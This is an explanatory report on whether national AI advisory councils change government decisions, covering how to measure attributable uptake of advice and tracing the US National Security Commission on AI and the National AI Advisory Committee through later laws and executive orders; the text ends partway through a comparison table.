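# Do national AI advisory councils change what governments decide?

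## What AI advisory councils are and how their influence can be measured

An AI advisory council is a group of outside experts whom a government appoints to advise it on artificial intelligence. The council can study a question, hear witnesses and write recommendations, but it cannot make rules, spend a budget or bind a minister. Governments use the names council, committee and commission largely interchangeably. A task force is different because it has one job and ends after a fixed time. Canada has had both kinds. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the ministry responsible, lists an Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence that dates from 2019, a task force that finished its work after the national AI strategy came out in June 2026, and a National Council that the Prime Minister launched in October 2026.

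Advisory councils are much older than AI. The OECD's *Policy Advisory Systems* compares arm's-length advisory bodies in 17 countries. In the United Kingdom, the Cabinet Office's *Functional Review of Bodies Providing Expert Advice to Government* (2017) counted 141 of them among 463 public bodies, excluding an unknown number of expert committees inside departments. Most are very small. A typical one has a chair, members and a secretariat, which is the staff who research, draft and follow up for the council. The secretariat usually comes from the sponsoring department, the ministry that appoints and hosts the council.

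Members normally serve as individuals and do not speak for their employers. For example, a statement in the records of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, describes Ireland's AI Advisory Council as a source of expert advice and not a representative forum.

### Regulators, parliamentary committees and testing institutes

Advisory councils are easy to confuse with several other institutions that deal with AI policy. A regulator has power delegated by the state, so it can issue binding rules, investigate and often impose fines. Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, distinguish expert groups from such bodies because expert groups have no independent authority to carry out policy or control public money. A parliamentary committee consists of elected legislators and answers to the legislature. It usually questions the government from outside,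 whereas a council works for the government that appointed it.

An in-house testing institute employs technical staff who run experiments on AI models and report what the models can do, while an advisory council gives opinions about what to do. Canada, for example, opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 and then set up a separate Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group to advise on risk.

### Why governments appoint them

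Officially, governments set up advisory bodies for their expertise. The Cabinet Office found that these bodies give ministers access to knowledge that a department could not practicably keep on its own payroll, and that the experts often provide it free of charge. Governments also want legitimacy. Hesstvedt and Christensen point out that opposition parties and the public may accept a policy more readily if it appears to rest on impartial knowledge. The experts' independence is also a risk for the minister, because they may recommend something the government does not want.

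Governments have some motives for creating advisory councils that the councils' terms of reference don't mention. *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews, 2024), a study of the US president's science council, lists several from earlier research: a committee can lend respectability to an existing proposal, take the blame for an unpopular decision, or postpone a decision. Contact with industry is another motive, and probably matters more in AI than in most fields because private companies build the most capable systems. Canada's new National Council, for example, brings together people from the public and private sectors to advise on matters including faster adoption of AI and the growth of national champions.

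A council can serve several of these purposes at once, which makes its success harder to judge. If a minister appointed a council to delay a bill, a year of meetings without a decision is what the minister wanted, however good the advice was.

### The features of design that may matter

Councils differ in ways that could plausibly affect whether anyone listens to them. These include their funding, secretariat, pay, right to publish, distance from ministers and legal basis, and whether the government has a duty to respond to them.

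The government nearly always funds the council. Under the UK's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), sponsoring organisations pay for their committees and must give them adequate staff and technology. This dependence is in one sense a weakness, because the sponsor can cut the budget. But Evans and Matthews also report the argument that public money spares a council from seeking funds from private parties with a stake in its advice. The Cabinet Office could not establish what British advisory bodies cost, partly because they publish no separate accounts.

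The secretariat may be the most underrated of the five features. It is supposed to give impartial support. The British code accepts that it usually comes from the sponsoring department, but says that departmental interests must not constrain it. Hesstvedt and Christensen interviewed 26 Norwegian academics and civil servants and assembled data on more than 400 temporary commissions with at least one academic member. Ministry civil servants made up 63 percent of the secretaries, and the secretariat usually did much of the writing. One academic described how staff had rewritten a chapter between meetings, cutting points on which the members had agreed. A council with no staff of its own therefore has too few people to do the work and uncertain control over the text. In its *Submission to the Government Office for Science's consultation* (2021), the Royal Society asked for a stronger secretariat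 role in Britain, arguing that the pandemic had shown how much depends on the exchange between committees and officials.

Pay affects how much time members can give. The British code lets the sponsor decide whether to pay members and guarantees only their expenses. The Portugal News (2024) reported that members of the Irish council are volunteers and meet at least three times a year. Volunteers with full-time jobs can comment on a draft but are less likely to write one, so low pay tends to give the secretariat more influence.

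A publication right is a council's power to publish its advice without the government's permission. It makes ignoring the advice politically riskier for a minister, because journalists and the opposition have read it, and it lets outsiders check what the council said and when. A council can publish its advice and still deliberate in private. Evans and Matthews treat private discussion as a sign that a council does substantive work, since members speak more candidly behind closed doors. In practice, bodies are often less open than they are supposed to be. Just under half of the British bodies whose websites the Cabinet Office checked had no easily accessible minutes.

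Ministerial distance is the number of steps between a council and the person who can make the decision. A council that reports to a prime minister is one step from many decisions. If another council reports to an official, who briefs a junior minister, who must persuade the cabinet, its advice can stall at any of those points. The British code recommends that chairs have regular access to ministers and to the department's chief scientific adviser. Being close to a leader also has a drawback, because the council can come to share the leader's view of what is worth proposing.

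A council's legal basis determines how easily a government can close it or change its members. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order or a minister's announcement. In Norway, the cabinet can create a commission without asking parliament. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act sets rules on balanced membership and open meetings, but presidents have wide freedom to decide what balance means.

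A strict duty to respond legally requires the government to answer advice publicly, usually by a deadline and with reasons for any refusal. Weaker versions are more common. Under the UK's Principles of Scientific Advice, included in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's documents (2023), a minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet the chair before making the final decision. This meeting is a courtesy, and there is no penalty for skipping it. The Cabinet Office found that practice varied widely. Some departments had a set period for replying, while some bodies could not find out why the government had rejected their advice.

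Councils also differ in whether they can give own-initiative advice, meaning advice on questions they choose themselves, or must wait for the government to ask. The Cabinet Office, in its good-practice indicators, advises departments to settle this with each body in advance. The Irish council answers requests and also sets its own workplan. A government that chooses the question can influence the answer. A Norwegian civil servant told Hesstvedt and Christensen that the finance ministry drafted mandates on the principle that "the questions you ask determine the answers you get".

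### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

Governments may use advice in very different ways. Researchers commonly distinguish three. *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making*, a study protocol that summarises the field, traces this scheme to the American policy scholar Carol Weiss and to later writers who expanded it. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of Weiss's 1979 article, lists seven meanings, which the later scheme compresses into three.

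In instrumental use, advice leads directly to a decision, as when a council recommends that every ministry publish a list of the automated systems it uses and the cabinet orders ministries to do so. In conceptual use, advice changes how people understand a problem but can't be tied to a single decision. *Describing the impact of health research* gives the example of equity, an idea that has become steadily more common in debates about how to pay for health care. In symbolic use, people cite the advice, or just the adviser's existence, to justify a position they already hold. For example, a minister under attack over a faulty welfare algorithm might appoint a council and then point to it whenever the opposition demands a law.

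Weiss, writing about social research in general, thought instrumental use was rare. She held that studies with a direct effect on decisions usually affected narrow, low-level ones. Commissioned research could steer a larger choice only if many conditions held at once. Among other things, someone with authority had to be facing a defined decision, the findings had to be clear and arrive while that person was still deciding, and no strong political interest could oppose them. Conceptual use seemed far more typical to her. Conaway, recommending Weiss's earlier work to educators, agrees that conceptual use is probably much more common than instrumental use.

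The scheme is useful for describing what happens to advice, but it is a poor measure of influence. In *Studying expert influence*, Christensen (2022) objects that researchers have had serious trouble telling the types apart in practice, and that knowing the type does not show how much the experts mattered. A government can appoint a commission for show and still end up following its advice. He proposes asking instead whether experts shaped a policy decision in line with preferences that came from their knowledge. He accepts that this definition excludes a change in officials' thinking until it alters a policy. Any count of decisions will therefore understate conceptual influence.

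### Why a match proves little

The obvious way to measure a council's influence is to compare its recommendations with later laws, budgets, rules, appointments and new bodies, and count the matches. Each match is uptake, but it is attributable uptake only if there is evidence that the government would have decided differently, or later, without the advice. Uptake can be much higher than attributable uptake.

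Officials may have planned a measure before the council recommended it. This is especially likely when the council's secretariat comes from the ministry, because the people who draft the council's report may work near the people who draft the bill, or may be the same people. The council then recommends the ministry's own idea back to it.

Members may also recommend what they expect the government to accept. Evans and Matthews describe how the US president's science council can circulate its recommendations among officials before issuing them. This can make the advice more practical, but it also removes some points on which the council and officials would have disagreed. The selection of members has a similar effect earlier. On the Norwegian commissions, more than a fifth of the academics had served repeatedly, but only under governments of one political bloc. None of the civil servants whom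 Hesstvedt and Christensen interviewed could recall a minister interfering with a commission at work, but a minister would have little need to interfere if the commission had the right mandate and members.

Vague recommendations also make influence hard to measure, because a call to "invest in AI skills" will match something in almost any budget. Christensen adds that other groups may have wanted the same thing and may have been the ones who secured it.

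Measurement can also understate a council's influence. If a council talks a minister out of a bad idea, policy does not change and nobody records the success. Advice given by telephone leaves no text to compare with the policy.

Christensen reviews five methods of measuring influence, each of which addresses part of the problem. Researchers can survey officials across many departments about whose advice mattered, but people tend to overstate their respect for evidence. Scoring how closely decisions match experts' initial preferences is more objective, yet it cannot separate influence from coincidence. Text-matching software can show that a passage in a white paper came from an advisory report, though the passage may only be background. Citation counts can cover hundreds of reports at once, but governments sometimes cite a report in order to reject it. In the fifth method, process-tracing,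 researchers follow a single decision from the experts' first position, through their access to decision-makers and the response they met, to the final text. This is slow and suits only a handful of cases, but it is the only one of the five methods that examines the causal link directly, and national AI councils are few enough to make it feasible.

### Five questions to ask of any recommendation

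A short version of process-tracing, usable on public records, comes down to these questions:

1. Was the advice specific enough that one could say the government had failed to follow it?
2. Did it come before the government had settled on the measure?
3. Did the decision match it, and in which details?
4. Is there evidence of a link, such as drafts, minutes, borrowed wording or testimony from people who took part?
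5. What did the government refuse?

The recommendations a government refused are easy to overlook, but they help measure a council's influence. A refusal shows that the council wanted something the government did not, which makes its other successes more credible. If the government accepted everything, the council may have been persuasive, or it may have recommended only what the government already wanted, and the acceptances alone cannot show which. Refusals are also needed to calculate the share of recommendations adopted, since two out of three means something different from two out of sixty.

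In a hypothetical case, a council publishes a report in March on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The council recommends a law requiring developers to send their safety test results to the state's testing institute 30 days before releasing such a model. It also recommends giving the institute 40 more staff and the power to block a release. In November the government introduces a bill that requires the results 14 days before release and gives the institute 15 more staff, but does not give anyone the power to block a release.

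The advice specified who must do what and by when, and it came eight months before the bill. But a planning paper from January, later obtained by a journalist, shows that the ministry had proposed a legal duty to report test results before the council did, though without a time limit. The time limit first appeared in an April draft, and according to a covering email, the minister asked for it after meeting the council's chair. This is good evidence of a link between the council's advice and the time limit, even though the government halved the period. The government also refused the blocking power, which suggests that the council had not simply written down what the ministry wanted. No document connects the 15 staff to the council's report, and the ordinary budget round may have funded them.

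The reporting duty therefore counts only as uptake, while the fixed period before release counts as attributable uptake. The staffing remains an open question. A press release saying that the government had acted on its council's advice would be accurate, but it would credit the council with a law that officials had begun to plan two months before the council reported.

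## The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in August 2018 to advise on how the United States could use AI for its security and defence. It did so in section 1051 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2019, a yearly law that sets policy for the Pentagon. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, had introduced a bill for such a commission that March, and the American Institute of Physics described her as the key lawmaker behind the provision.

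Under the act, the secretaries of defence and commerce and the chairs and ranking members (the senior members from the minority party) of six congressional committees appointed the 15 commissioners, so legislators chose most of them. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was his deputy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that later sued the commission, lists the other members and their employers. Four worked for large technology companies: Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon Web Services, Andrew Moore led Google's cloud AI business and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research labs. Steve Chien, Ken Ford, William Mark, Jason Matheny and José-Marie Griffiths came from universities and research institutes. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment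 fund, and Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist. Mignon Clyburn had been a communications regulator, and Katharina McFarland had overseen Pentagon purchasing.

The commission was a temporary body within the executive branch, but it reported to both the President and Congress, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020) in EPIC's lawsuit. Its members were federal employees while it existed. Congress first set it to end in October 2020, then extended it by a year. This arrangement gave the commissioners near-direct access to the committees that write the defence act, and the Pentagon could not close the commission if it disliked the advice.

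The commission also had money, which Edwards (2018), in *FY 2019 NDAA to Authorize $10M for AI National Security Commission*, put at $10 million for the first year. It had a full-time staff under an executive director, Yll Bajraktari, who wrote in NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director* that departments had also lent it civilian and military personnel. The Pentagon helped with office space, contracting and human resources, according to an official description on LittleSis, a database of powerful people and organisations. The commission was therefore less independent administratively than legally, but it still had far more capacity than a council of volunteers. Its workforce team alone held 11 working groups and interviewed more than 150 experts.

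### Writing advice as legislation

The commission issued an initial report in July 2019 and an interim report that November, with 27 preliminary judgments about the state of AI and national security. The commissioners then decided to release recommendations every quarter, as they became confident of them. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), published that March, explained that holding ideas back for a final report a year later would not serve the national interest.

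The commissioners timed their advice to the budget. The President had just sent Congress his spending request, committees were working on the laws for fiscal 2021, and agencies were still spending the money for 2020. The commissioners divided the advice into seven parts, each of which could stand alone as a memo, so that an official concerned with hiring could skip the material on microchips. One part, on foreign threats, was classified. They included a funding table and draft legislative language at the back. They generally proposed funding the defence recommendations by moving money within existing totals, but their civilian research proposals needed Congress to raise the totals.

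Draft text saves legislators work when they have least time for it. If a commission recommends only that government "improve technical hiring", a congressional aide must still decide which official must act, under which statute and by when. A draft clause settles these points and gives the committee something to amend. In the House debate on the fiscal 2021 defence act, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 6395* (2020), the Armed Services chairman, Adam Smith, apologised to Congress's drafting lawyers for handing them ideas at two o'clock on a Sunday morning. Describing the commission's approach at an event in 2021, Schmidt said that lawmakers would have "a hundred pages of legislation that they could just pass", according to The Blaze, a conservative outlet.

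The commissioners also lobbied for their text. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, they joined two other commissions in a letter urging the armed services committees to put workforce proposals in the 2021 act. Four of them testified in September 2020 at a House Armed Services Committee hearing, published as *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). Schmidt told the members that the commission had been working with them and their staffs to turn its ideas into specific recommendations. That cooperation made the advice easier to enact, but it also makes the commission's influence harder to measure, because some of the recommendations may have started with the congressional staff.

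The final report came out on 1 March 2021. It had 16 chapters, followed by "blueprints for action" with more draft legislation and draft executive orders. VentureBeat gave its length as 756 pages. The commission stayed open until 1 October 2021. According to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*, Bajraktari said that the commissioners would work with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon, and concentrate on getting proposals into the next defence act.

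### Nineteen recommendations or 190 laws

Stefanik and James Langevin, the Democrat who by then chaired her subcommittee, put 11 provisions from the March 2020 recommendations into the House version of the 2021 defence act. Most concerned the workforce. Stefanik said at the September hearing that the amendments "originated from the Commission's first quarter recommendations". Her statement is unusually direct evidence linking advice to a bill, although both legislators had reason to praise a body their own committee had created.

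The final act contained 19 of the commission's recommendations, according to its former spokesperson Tara Rigler, quoted in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). The commission's closing statement, reported by Executive Gov, gave the number as "over 19". Smith told the House that the act implemented "a number of the provisions" from the commission led by Schmidt and Work, which he mistakenly called a defence policy board.

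The Batch, an AI newsletter, also printed a much larger figure. Citing an article in Wired, it reported that the commission's recommendations had entered "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. This cannot be a count of statutes, because Congress numbers its public laws in order, and the defence act for fiscal 2022, signed in the last week of December 2021, was only the 81st law from the Congress that had convened that January. All 19 recommendations that Rigler counted were in a single law.

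On 22 September 2021 the commission announced on Twitter that its work had inspired "hundreds of bills", some of them already law. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), a critical essay for EPIC, reproduces the post. Most bills die in committee. The figure of 190 is therefore probably a count of bills, or of passages within bills, that took up some recommendation, which somebody later called "laws". The Batch does not list them, so the number can't be used to measure uptake.

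Nineteen is a better number, but it should be compared with the total number of recommendations. By September 2020 the commission had published more than 80, which would make the share adopted in the 2021 act less than a quarter. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since many of the 80 asked departments to do things that required no law. A fairer one would use only legislative proposals, as FDD (2020), a Washington think tank, did for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a sister body on cyber security. FDD found that the same act adopted 25 of that commission's 52 legislative recommendations. Langevin, who sat on the cyber commission, told the House that the number was 27, so even for one act and one commission, the count depends on who decides whether a provision matches a recommendation.

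According to FDD, commissions that Congress did not create in response to a disaster have had about 31 percent of their recommendations adopted in full. The *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025) from CSC 2.0, the cyber commission's successor project, rated about 35 percent of the commission's 82 original recommendations as fully implemented after five years. The AI commission's result in its first defence act was therefore respectable for a body of its kind, and probably not exceptional.

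### Three recommendations that became law

The histories of individual recommendations are more informative than the totals. In March 2020 the commissioners proposed an AI literacy course for human resources staff, so that the people screening applicants for technical jobs would know what to look for. Griffiths told the House subcommittee in September that the pending act contained such training and urged Congress to keep it. Rigler later named it among the recommendations in the final act. The change is very small, but it is a good candidate for one attributable to the commission, because it is hard to think of another group that would have asked for it in 2020.

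The director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main office for putting AI to use, reported to the department's chief information officer. The commission also recommended that the director report to the Secretary of Defense, so that AI projects could get past obstruction lower down. Within a year, Congress moved the office up in section 232 of the act, but placed it under the deputy secretary instead. Congress changed this detail but kept the proposal's purpose, which suggests that it considered the proposal on its merits.

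The third was the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who do not work at large companies. The commissioners asked for a task force to study it and a pilot programme. Congress created the task force in section 5106, in the same part of the act that set up the National AI Advisory Committee, but did not create the pilot. The commission deserves only part of the credit, because Stanford University was campaigning for a similar "national research cloud" at the time and the task force might well have come about anyway. In 2023, Bajraktari was still asking senators to establish and fund the resource (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*).

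Some of the government decisions that the commission's supporters cite as matching its advice were planned before it gave that advice. Rigler told The Batch that the State Department had formed a cyberspace bureau in January 2021 in response to the commission's concerns. But the department had notified Congress of its plan for the bureau in June 2019, before the commission issued its first report. In March 2020, the commissioners recommended that the government immediately double civilian AI research funding to $2 billion. As they acknowledged, the President's budget had promised the month before to double it by 2022, so they were only asking for the money sooner.

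A provision can also become law without changing much. In March 2020 the commissioners proposed a steering committee on emerging technology, chaired by the deputy secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the second-ranking national intelligence official. Section 236 of the 2021 act allowed, but did not require, the Secretary of Defense to form such a committee. In the act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, with the same two defence officials as chairs. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the new committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and that there was no public sign it existed by the end of June 2026. They warn that such bodies can become a formality unless someone senior spends time on them.

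### What Congress did not adopt

The final report's largest recommendation was to double civilian AI research spending every year, from $2 billion in fiscal 2022 to $32 billion in fiscal 2026. By Winters's figures, the Biden administration requested $1.7 billion for 2022, less than the commission had wanted for the year before. Bajraktari repeated the call for $32 billion in his 2023 statement. In May 2024 four senators adopted it as a goal in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, a policy roadmap that appropriated nothing. By then, $32 billion had become the standard figure in discussions of AI research budgets, a form of conceptual influence that did not fund any research.

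The digital service academy fared little better. Clyburn presented it to the House subcommittee as an independent federal institution that would educate technologists, who would then have to work for a period as civil servants. She argued that the existing scholarship schemes were too small and could not give their graduates a shared professional culture. Congress did not found the school. Instead, in the defence act for fiscal 2023, it created a "Cyber and Digital Service Academy" for the Pentagon, which despite its name is a scholarship scheme at existing universities, the kind of measure Clyburn had called inadequate.

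The commissioners also wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, chaired by the Vice President, to write a national technology strategy. No president had created the council by 2023, when Bajraktari asked for it again.

The commission's choice of bill explains some of these failures. The defence act is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year, and Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. It is well suited to changing a reporting line or requiring a course. But it only authorises spending, and the money comes from separate appropriations acts, so it could not by itself deliver $32 billion for research. Congress could have used it to create the Technology Competitiveness Council, but did not. The 2021 act had established a national cyber director within the President's own office, which Langevin counted among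 the cyber commission's most important successes. For the AI commission, at least, the outcome is close to Carol Weiss's view that commissioned research mostly affects narrow decisions.

### Making the Pentagon answer

After the commission closed, Congress required the Secretary of Defense to report on its recommendations once a year for two years, under section 247 of the defence act for fiscal 2022. The section, reproduced in the AI-law database ETO AGORA as *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, covers every recommendation that concerned the Pentagon. For each one, the Secretary had to state whether he intended to implement it. If he did, he had to supply a timeline, a plan and a list of any extra money or powers required. If he thought it inadvisable or unfeasible, he had to explain why. He also had to brief the defence committees every year on progress and the department's spending.

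Another clause required the Secretary to also justify any claim that the Pentagon was already carrying out a recommendation through a separate effort. This justification matters for measuring the commission's influence, because such a claim implies that its advice made no difference.

Section 247 comes close to a strict duty to respond, with some gaps. The Pentagon had to send its reports to congressional committees, but the section did not require it to publish them. The duty lapsed after two years and did not cover the civilian departments, which were responsible for much of what the commission had proposed. The Pentagon faced no penalty for a weak justification beyond the committees' displeasure. Still, few advisory bodies get a law that makes the recipient explain each refusal, and the commission got one largely because its readers in Congress had the power to pass it.

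### Commercial interests and closed meetings

The main criticism of the commission was that its members stood to profit from its advice. They included senior figures from Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which all sell computing services to the government. Winters lists Schmidt's investments, including Rebellion Defense, which develops AI for the military, and a 20 percent stake in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* similarly charges that Schmidt promoted semiconductor subsidies that Congress passed in 2022 and that could benefit companies in his network.

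In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had helped write AI laws without disclosing his investments in AI start-ups, a story repeated on sites such as Slashdot (*Google's Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments*). Winters reports more precisely that Schmidt had filed a 38-page financial disclosure with the government, far longer than those of his colleagues. Officials could therefore examine his interests, but the government withheld the entire document from the public when EPIC asked for a copy.

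When Defense One (2021) asked Horvitz about the charge of bias, he said that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained on some recommendations. VentureBeat reported that he and Moore had abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest. Chapter 11 contained the proposals on research spending and the research resource, which would need a lot of the kind of computing power that their employers sell. Abstaining on two of the sixteen chapters addresses the most obvious conflicts. It does less to address the report's general argument that the United States must spend heavily to stay ahead of China, because every large AI company could expect to gain from that argument.

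The provisions that Congress adopted give the critics limited support, because nobody makes much money from a course for human resources staff or a change to the Pentagon's organisation chart, and Congress did not grant the largest sums. EPIC's complaint about what the commissioners left out is stronger. They recommended impact assessments, an independent auditor and a task force to consider legal restrictions on government AI, but they did not ask Congress to enact any firm limits on its use. They also did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons.

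EPIC also objected to the commission's secrecy. The full commission met five times between March 2019 and January 2020, behind closed doors and without public notice, and received more than 100 briefings in its first year. EPIC requested its records and access to its meetings, and sued in September 2019 after getting neither. The government argued that the commission was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request existing documents. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that it was. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings and the release of papers as the work goes on. McFadden rejected that argument too on 1 June 2020, reasoning that a single body could comply with both laws because one covered existing records and the other covered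 ongoing work. He dismissed some of EPIC's other claims because the commission had no power to make binding decisions. The parties settled in July 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021).

In the preface to NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners presented their openness as a commitment to transparency. They listed five public sessions with about 15 hours of discussion streamed online, more than 2,500 pages of released records and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. They did not mention that a judge had ordered them to open their meetings. The commission did become open, but too late to affect the advice that Congress took up first, because the commissioners had published the recommendations behind the 11 House provisions in March 2020, before the public could attend any of their meetings.

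## The US National AI Advisory Committee and the President's science council

The National Security Commission was temporary, but the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the defence act for fiscal 2021, created a permanent advisory council on AI. It required the Secretary of Commerce to appoint a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the President and the National AI Initiative Office, the White House office that coordinates federal AI work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, supplies the committee's secretariat. NIST's official web page for the committee, *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*, lists its subjects, which include American competitiveness, the AI workforce, legal rights and cooperation with other countries.

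The department took until April 2022 to set up the committee, and its volunteer members first met that May. NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) names 23 members. Eleven worked for technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Anthropic. Six were university professors, and the others came from a software trade association, a trade union federation and non-profit groups. The chair, Miriam Vogel, ran one of these non-profits, EqualAI. A subcommittee on law enforcement included an assistant police chief from Miami, a lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union and the head of AI at Palantir.

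On paper the committee advises the President directly, but in practice its advice passes through other officials first. Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* reported in early 2025 that a finished report would go first to NIST and the Commerce Secretary, who would eventually submit it to the White House. NAIAC also had no patrons in Congress like the security commission's. The office it was supposed to advise may have been understaffed, since NAIAC asked the incoming administration in January 2025 to "fully staff and resource" that office.

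### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

NAIAC works under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, the law that EPIC used against the security commission. The act applies when the President or a federal agency sets up a group that includes outsiders to get its collective advice. It requires open meetings, public papers and a balanced membership, and the agency must file a charter and announce meetings in advance. According to the Department of Commerce's *Federal Advisory Committees*, the purpose is to let the public know about meetings and take part in them. Groups made up entirely of federal employees are exempt, as are most subcommittees that report to a parent committee.

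Courts enforce these rules. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a reprint of an analysis by the journal Nature, describes two cases from 2026. In January a court ruled against the Energy Department, whose secretary had picked five researchers to review climate science but had not announced the group or opened its discussions to the public. In March a judge temporarily blocked new appointments to the government's main vaccine committee because they probably broke the balance rule.

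A little-known provision of the act also requires the President to respond when a committee that advises him submits a public report to him. He has a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do about its recommendations, or why he will do nothing. The act sets no penalty for failing to respond. When NAIAC's members later listed their successes, they quoted an executive order but no response made under this provision.

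A less visible provision gives officials much more control by barring a committee from meeting unless a designated federal officer calls the meeting or approves it in advance. An administration that does not want a committee's advice can therefore keep the committee but never convene it.

### Eight claimed adoptions

NAIAC published its first-year report in May 2023, and later summarized it as containing 14 objectives and 24 actions. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. The White House Office of Management and Budget followed it in March 2024 with a memorandum on how agencies should use AI. In its second-year report, NAIAC listed eight sets of recommendations under the heading "Adoptions to Date" and paired each with a passage from the executive order.

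They worded the report fairly cautiously and called each passage a "corresponding" action. The summary makes a stronger claim, that the order "operationalized many of NAIAC's recommendations". The timing fits, since the advice came more than five months before the order. But the order contained over 100 requirements for agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. With that many requirements, some would probably have matched the committee's advice even if it had no influence.

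The requirement for chief AI officers is the strongest evidence that the committee influenced policy. Its members had proposed a senior official in each agency who would promote AI, manage its risks and check that purchases followed the agency's principles. The order required such an officer and described the job in similar terms, and the budget office's memorandum gave agencies 60 days to name one. But in December 2020 President Trump had already signed an order requiring agencies to name officials responsible for its AI principles, so the committee was proposing a stronger version of an existing role. The members cited no draft, minutes or testimony showing that the White House took the idea from them.

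The claim about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is weaker. The committee had urged the government to carry out the plan for it, and the order launched a pilot. However, the order cited a different adviser, describing the pilot as "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force", the study group from the 2021 defence act.

In several other pairs, the government did much less than the committee had asked for, or something different. The members wanted an Emerging Technology Council to coordinate technology policy across government, including its effects on trade and labour. Biden created a White House AI Council, which dealt only with AI and whose main task was to see that agencies carried out AI policies, including his order. The committee members wanted lower barriers for foreign AI experts, and the order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the rules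 and make whatever changes the secretary thought necessary. On the workforce, their main proposal was an accredited digital service academy, which the security commission had already failed to get from Congress. The corresponding passage tells officials to identify hiring priorities. The members also asked for a new multilateral AI research institute, which they matched with a general instruction to the Secretary of State to lead international efforts.

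The government arguably went further than the committee advised on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the harms of AI systems. The committee had suggested piloting it in at least three agencies, while the order, as the members summarised it, called on a range of agencies to adopt it. NIST had written the framework before the committee reported, so the members could claim credit only for spreading it. The eighth pair concerns partnerships to build AI models for science, energy and national security.

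The members did not list the proposals the White House had refused, which would include the academy and the research institute. Comparing the eight pairs with the 24 actions would not give a success rate, because several pairs combine four or five separate proposals. There is one close match, several loose ones and no established case of the government adopting a proposal because the committee made it. By the time of the summary, the committee had held 26 public sessions, interviewed more than 70 experts and written 18 sets of recommendations.

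### What survived the repeal

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The budget office's memorandum stayed in force until April, when a new one replaced it. The GAO's review shows what was still in place in July 2025.

The new memorandum keeps the chief AI officers, requiring every agency to have one and the budget office to convene them in a council. This shows that two administrations that disagreed about most of AI policy both found the idea useful. It also makes the committee's influence harder to establish, because either administration might have created the posts without the committee's prompting.

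The risk framework also survived, and NIST must still maintain it, but the instructions in Biden's order about using it are no longer in force. In his AI plan of July 2025, Trump told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. The plan also supported the research resource, which continued as a pilot.

The White House AI Council is not among the ten oversight and advisory groups that the GAO found. The passages on immigration, hiring and international leadership lapsed with the order. The committee had recommended strengthening 18F, a team of technologists who built digital services for other agencies, but under the new administration the General Services Administration closed it in March 2025.

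### Ten priorities for a new president

A working group of the committee began writing advice for the next administration in late 2024. The draft is dated 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the members voted on the report on 28 January. They said they had developed their recommendations to align with the administration's priorities. Footnotes tie each of the five main themes to an order, plan or budget from Trump's first term. Civil rights, on which the committee had advised Biden, has no heading of its own among the ten priorities.

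The members also began by telling Trump that he had signed the act that mandated their committee on 20 December 2019. In fact, he had vetoed the defence bill that contained the act, and Congress overrode his veto on 1 January 2021.

On 23 January, between the committee's draft and its vote, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan. The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* that July. The table compares the committee's proposals with the plan's contents.

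| Priority | What the committee proposed | What the Action Plan contains |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | A national summit within a year; a joint strategy for workers whom AI displaces | A Labor Department research hub on AI and jobs; retraining for displaced workers; no summit |
| AI literacy | A national campaign for all Americans | AI skills as a priority for existing education and training funds; no public campaign |
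| Education | A version of NIST's risk framework for schools; "Education Hackathons" | Neither |
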